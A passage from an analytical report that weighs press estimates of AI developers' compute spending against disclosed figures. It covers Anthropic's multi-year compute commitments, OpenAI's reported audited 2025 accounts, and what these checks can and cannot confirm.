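These totals cover payments that run to 2045, so none of them is a single year's spending (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
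| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The fall in commitments after 2030 doesn't mean spending will fall, since Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts before then. Business Today cites a broker's note that gives two figures, about $452 billion due before the end of 2030 and $451.2 billion of leases that haven't started. The first figure groups commitments by date and the second by type, so many leases are included in both. Adding the figures counts those leases twice, even though the sum is close to the total commitments.

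The $70.7 billion due in the next year is the most useful figure for a forecaster. It is 3.3 times the roughly $21.7 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the year to September 2026. Actual spending could be lower if suppliers deliver late. It could also be higher, because Anthropic buys extra computing at short notice and the total excludes contracts without fixed amounts.

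Spreading each contract evenly over its term gives a worse estimate. Tom's Hardware did this for the five contracts with the largest stated amounts, using the full monthly rate for SpaceX, and got $103 billion a year. It warned that payments would rise as capacity arrived, and the November figures confirm this. The amount due on all contracts in the first year is almost a third less than $103 billion.

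Cash payments could also be a misleading measure of annual costs. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to pay rent on its main Broadcom lease, according to IBTimes UK. The lease's rent totals $125.2 billion, so Anthropic could pay about a third of it without using cash at the time. An estimate based on cash payments would miss that third while the chips were running.

### OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts

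OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but in June 2026 Zitron reported figures from its audited 2025 accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. He reported revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which were payments to Microsoft.

Half of $34 billion puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $17 billion, 4 per cent above the $16.3 billion that earlier press reports gave for OpenAI's cloud spending, but the two amounts cover different things. The payments to Microsoft reportedly included about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, or $2.6 billion, which would leave up to $14.4 billion for Microsoft's cloud. The press total, unlike the payments to Microsoft, should also include computing that OpenAI rented from other companies.

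If the $16.3 billion was right, OpenAI paid other cloud companies at least $1.9 billion. If "nearly half" means 45 per cent, the amount rises to $3.6 billion. Either amount is plausible for a company that was adding suppliers. The accounts are therefore consistent with the earlier estimate, but they don't confirm it the way Anthropic's prospectus confirmed the $6.8 billion. Confirming it would require OpenAI's own total for computing, which the reported figures don't include.

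The accounts also show that a cloud bill is a poor measure of a developer's total costs. OpenAI's estimated cloud bill was only 48 per cent of what it spent. At Anthropic, compute and infrastructure were at most 58 per cent of 2025 expenses, whereas the earlier estimates of $6.8 billion for compute and $9.7 billion for total spending had implied 70 per cent.

### Why two companies are a small test

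Press reports of annual computing spending held up for Anthropic and are plausible for OpenAI. The estimates that failed relied on an extra assumption, such as which costs a reported loss included, what fee a cloud partner charged or whether growth was steady. An analyst can reasonably trust a leaked annual total more than a figure inferred from it.

Two companies are too few to show how often such totals are right. If each press total had only an even chance of falling within 20 per cent of the truth, both would still be that close a quarter of the time. The three measured errors for 2025 in the first table above were all underestimates, but their causes differ, so there is no good reason to raise other companies' figures by a standard percentage.

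The successful estimates also came from similar sources. Journalists probably got the spending totals from the companies' own documents or from people who had seen them, so agreement with the accounts mainly shows that the leaks were accurate. It provides little evidence about the accuracy of methods that start from chip sales or satellite images, or of estimates for laboratories such as Google DeepMind that don't publish separate accounts.

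The capacity models remain largely untested, because the prospectus doesn't give capacity in gigawatts and the reported OpenAI figures don't include a chip count. Even exact spending figures don't show the price per chip-hour. The accounts also don't state how many operations went into any model, so estimates of training compute can't be checked against them.
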